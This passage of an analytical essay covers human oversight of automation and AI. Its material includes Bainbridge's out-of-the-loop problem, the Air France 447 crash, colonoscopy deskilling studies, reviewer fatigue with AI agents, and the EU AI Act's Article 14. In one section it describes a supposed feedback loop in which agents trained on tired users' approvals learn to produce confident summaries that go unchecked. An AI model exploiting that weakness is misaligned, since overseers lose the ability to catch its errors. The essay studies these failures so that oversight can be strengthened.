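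Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. When automation takes over active control, people lose practice and situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening), so they respond badly when the automation fails. Practice can preserve the skill, but even a very skilled pilot who has just woken up needs time to find out what the aircraft is doing.

Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can replace this watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing them. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for checking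 those decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The JAMA essay starts from much the same premise and concludes that the human should leave the loop. Bainbridge expected people to stay, partly because the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems without them.

She recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. Some operators evidently wanted the practice. At one plant, they switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. She also wanted machines to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can correct it. But she opposed making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Planted errors carry the same risk, though an employer can reduce it by telling reviewers that some errors are planted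 and reporting the model's real error rate separately.

In her view, the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She argues from other people's experiments in a short paper, and doesn't estimate how fast skills fade or how often takeovers fail.

### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, so two co-pilots were in control when the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

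*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes a flight on which the left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61. The crew could have kept the aircraft's attitude and thrust steady until the correct readings returned. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet towards 38,000, losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, but he lowered the nose only part of the way, then raised it again.

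A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and lowering the nose corrects this. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The one flying may have believed that they were going too fast. The guidance bars on his display, which show a pilot where to point the nose, had disappeared and then reappeared, indicating a climb, and the BEA thinks he probably tried to follow them.

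The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, because the computers rejected the readings that trigger it. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, which silenced it again. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and didn't identify the stall either.

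Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had experienced stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with the stall announced in advance. So they lacked the necessary skill more because they had never acquired it than because they had lost it, which is what Bainbridge feared for operators who had never worked without automation.

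Authority in the cockpit was also unclear. The captain had implicitly left the co-pilot who was flying in charge, although that co-pilot had 807 hours on this type of aircraft and his colleague had 4,479. After the disconnection, the colleague began to lead, though neither of them said so. At one point the colleague took the controls, and the co-pilot who had been flying took them back almost immediately without a word.

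The accident fits the out-of-the-loop problem, but it doesn't separate the effect of that problem from the effect of the confusing displays, which a well-practised crew would also have faced. Better equipment might also have prevented the emergency. Air France had started replacing that model of probe, and its first aircraft got the new one on 30 May, the day before the flight took off. A single accident also can't show how many others the autopilot prevented.

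### Challenge, practice and reporting

Airlines try to catch pilots' errors by having one pilot fly while the other monitors. The monitoring pilot must speak up if something is wrong. Crew resource management, which airlines began teaching around 1980, trains crews to communicate, share tasks and challenge each other regardless of rank.

On Air France 447, the monitoring co-pilot's challenge worked for about half a minute. After his calls to descend, the nose came down from about 11 degrees to 6. The BEA describes the corrections he called for as imprecise but sufficient for managing the situation in the short term. He then turned to calling the captain back, and nobody was checking the pitch when the nose rose again. A reviewer who objects once and moves on can fail in the same way if nobody confirms that the correction lasted.

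Evidence that crew resource management training works is harder to find than evidence of its limits. French rules required an annual assessment of each crew's teamwork, but instructors had no common standard, so nobody could compare crews objectively. Flying has become much safer since airlines adopted the training, but accident records can't show how much of the gain came from it, because aircraft, navigation and collision warnings improved over the same decades.

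The BEA recommended regular exercises in manual stall recovery, including at high altitude, and training scenarios that surprise the crew. European and American regulators have since made stall recovery training compulsory. Its effect on accidents would be very hard to detect. Suppose that without the training, one flight in 20 million would end in this kind of accident, so that five would be expected in 100 million flights. Even if the training did nothing, there would be a 12% chance of two or fewer, so seeing only two would not be strong evidence that it worked.

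Incident reporting had a clearer effect, though only on the equipment. Earlier reports of iced probes led to tests, warnings to pilots and the replacement programme. But the same incidents contained signs that crews were failing to apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure and dismissing stall warnings as false. The airline, manufacturer and authorities didn't act on those signs. Because the flights had stayed close to their paths, everyone assumed the procedure was protecting them. Pilots' reports were often too vague to reveal the problem, and the authority received so many that it struggled to pick out the serious ones.

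A laboratory could make the same mistake by recording only the agent's errors. If the biologist approves a faulty analysis and a collaborator happens to catch it, the record should include her approval as well as the agent's error. Otherwise the laboratory may improve the agent without learning that its own review doesn't work.

### Colonoscopy after AI

In medicine, researchers have measured more directly how using AI affects experts' skill. During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

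In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

| | Before routine use of AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations in which doctors found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
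| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The researchers didn't assign anyone at random, so something else that changed between the two periods could explain the fall. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation, a general trend and a different mix of patients. The patient mix is a particular worry because, once a centre has the software, doctors may leave it off for certain kinds of patient. The confidence interval also matches a calculation that treats all 1,443 examinations as independent, and it could be too narrow if the change differed much between the 19 doctors. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, so some of the fall may reflect doctors searching less carefully once they had got used to having help.

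Sánchez found no other study that measured deskilling directly. AI software for colonoscopy might also teach doctors what to look for. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which describes a prospective trial in Norway, notes that there is little evidence on whether the software improves or weakens doctors' skill over time.

### When lost skill matters

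Someone who puts capability first can reply that unaided skill matters little if the tool is always available and does better than the person. Few people worry that accountants have become slower at long division. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of examinations with AI and 46.6% without it, a gain about twice the size of the loss in the Polish study.

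How often the tool must be available depends on how much it helps. Suppose doctors' unaided rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland, and their rate with AI is A. Overall detection improves if the share of examinations with AI exceeds

(28.4 − 22.4)/(A − 22.4)

If AI raises detection to 35%, it has to be available about 48% of the time to offset the loss of skill. If it raises detection only to 30%, it has to be available 79% of the time. If detection with AI is no better than the original rate, any loss of skill lowers overall detection unless the tool is always available. This last case is plausible. In another randomised trial, *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, experienced doctors had a detection rate of 44% with AI and 43% without it, although they found more of one less common type of lesion with AI.

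The same figures suggest that practising on real patients can lower detection overall. Suppose doctors could keep their full unaided skill by doing a tenth of their examinations without AI. If AI raises detection to 35%, those practice sessions lower the average to 34.3%. Practice then improves detection overall only if the tool is unavailable more than about 10% of the time. Practising on a simulator avoids this loss, if the simulator is realistic enough to preserve the skill.

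Two assumptions in these calculations favour the capability view. One is that the tool fails at random. The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected because of unusual conditions that also made the aircraft harder to fly. An AI tool that fails mainly on unusual cases will likewise leave experts with the work for which they most need practice.

Contrary to the other assumption, people may do worse with AI after losing some skill. Polyp software can only mark what the camera shows, and the doctor still has to steer the camera and decide which marks are real. If the loss of skill lowered detection with AI from 35% to 34%, the practice sessions would be worthwhile even if the software never failed.

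Loss of skill matters most where a person's job is to check the AI, because the share of errors they catch depends partly on that skill. An organisation can reasonably trust a strong model and accept that its staff will lose the skill, or keep reviewers and pay for their practice. It makes little sense to rely on reviewers while removing the work that taught them to review.

### Do agents wear down their overseers?

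Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and strengthen it, summing it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate to agents spend less time looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, so they get worse at both. People who learn a task with an agent may never develop the expertise to check it. Because the agent rarely needs help, its overseer loses track of what it is doing and starts approving requests by habit.

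They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies evaluate and train agents partly on users' approval. If tired users approve a confident summary without checking it, the company may count that as a success and train the agent to produce more such summaries. Users then review the next summary even less carefully.

The position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence for its claims varies in strength. Experiments clearly show that people accept wrong advice and that attention falls during a long session. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, refused fewer dangerous commands as they handled more requests. But a tired reviewer may recover overnight, so a decline within one session doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability.

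Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on users' own reports, older research on automation and early studies of chatbots as evidence that agents in particular may cause lasting losses of skill. One of those studies found reduced brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with a language model, but it doesn't show that they later became worse at catching errors. The feedback loop is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues label "potential".

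They propose that developers and employers combine several kinds of support for reviewers. Developers could have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, or have the agent present related changes as one batch. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, schedule regular work without AI and stop rewarding reviewers for volume. Nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. A reviewer who misses planted errors could get a break or retraining.

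Some of these ideas have experimental support. Independent first judgements improved accuracy in *Beyond AI advice*, and planted targets helped people find more targets of the same kind. Other ideas are new, including a proposal to track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues don't test the ideas together, so their combined effect on residual error is unknown.

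They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer whose employer flags quick approvals can wait before clicking. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by noting that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code had already changed how they supervised it, though nobody has measured whether they caught more errors.

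### Responsibility without control

A skilled reviewer can notice an error and still be unable to stop it. Suppose the biologist's technician finds the discarded wells an hour before a grant deadline. If he has no right to delay the application, it will go out unchanged.

Time and authority affect the reviewer's rates in the error model. A reviewer with enough of both might correct 80% of wrong outputs and spoil 2% of correct ones. If the AI errs 10% of the time, 3.8% of outputs are still wrong after her review. If she has time to check only 70% of outputs properly, and her colleagues accept only 60% of her changes, her employer can still say that a qualified expert reviews everything, but both of her rates fall to 42% of their former values and 7.4% of outputs are wrong at the end.

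If one of those errors causes harm, she may also get the blame. Passi and Singh call this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the overseer similarly takes the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely. They recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. They also want deployers to require an independent review of incidents and access to the records.

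Blame can change the error rates too. A reviewer who expects punishment for every missed error, but not for needless changes, has a reason to change correct outputs more often. An employer who can blame the reviewer also has less reason to pay for the time she needs.

Seventeen years after the crash of Air France 447, the courts still haven't settled who was responsible. In 2023 a court cleared Air France and Airbus, finding some "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026, an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airways reports that the court thought the companies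 should have dealt sooner with known risks, including icing and inadequate pilot training. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

The pilots could physically control the aircraft until it left the limits of normal flight, but they lacked the practice and information to control it well. A reviewer with an "override" button can be in the same position.

### Article 14

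Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what the system produces. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

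These duties don't apply yet. A November 2025 document from the Council of the EU gave August 2026 and August 2027 as the starting dates for the high-risk rules, including human oversight, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The software company viso.ai, in *Everything You Need to Know About the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products and adds that the amendment didn't simplify the oversight duties themselves.

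Article 14 generally requires that people be able to oversee a system, not that they approve every output, so a company could let a strong model decide most cases and still comply. The article calls for overseers to have both the right to intervene and the understanding that makes intervention useful. Passi and Singh found that agent builders neglected that understanding. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that overseers must catch. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether people can realistically follow them.

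There is no evidence yet that such a duty improves outputs, and the error model gives no reason to expect that having an overseer would improve them by itself. The duty could help if it leads providers to show reviewers better evidence, or leads employers to give reviewers real authority. It could also make outputs worse if a company responds by letting hurried reviewers overrule a more accurate model. Even then, a legislator might want an overseer for other reasons, such as giving a rejected applicant someone who can reconsider the decision.

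Aviation shows that compliance doesn't guarantee competence. The crew of Air France 447 were fully licensed and their training met the regulations, but the BEA concluded that pilots' training, together with the design of the stall warning, didn't reliably produce the expected response. Official inspectors mostly checked whether airlines followed the rules. They observed only about one Air France flight in 4,000, and crews generally knew how to behave when an inspector was watching.

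To find out whether Article 14 works, a regulator would have to measure how many errors overseers catch and how many they introduce. The test cases would need to have known answers and be indistinguishable to the overseers from ordinary work. The regulator would need figures from both before and after the duty applies, which leaves about a year to collect the earlier figures for recruitment systems.
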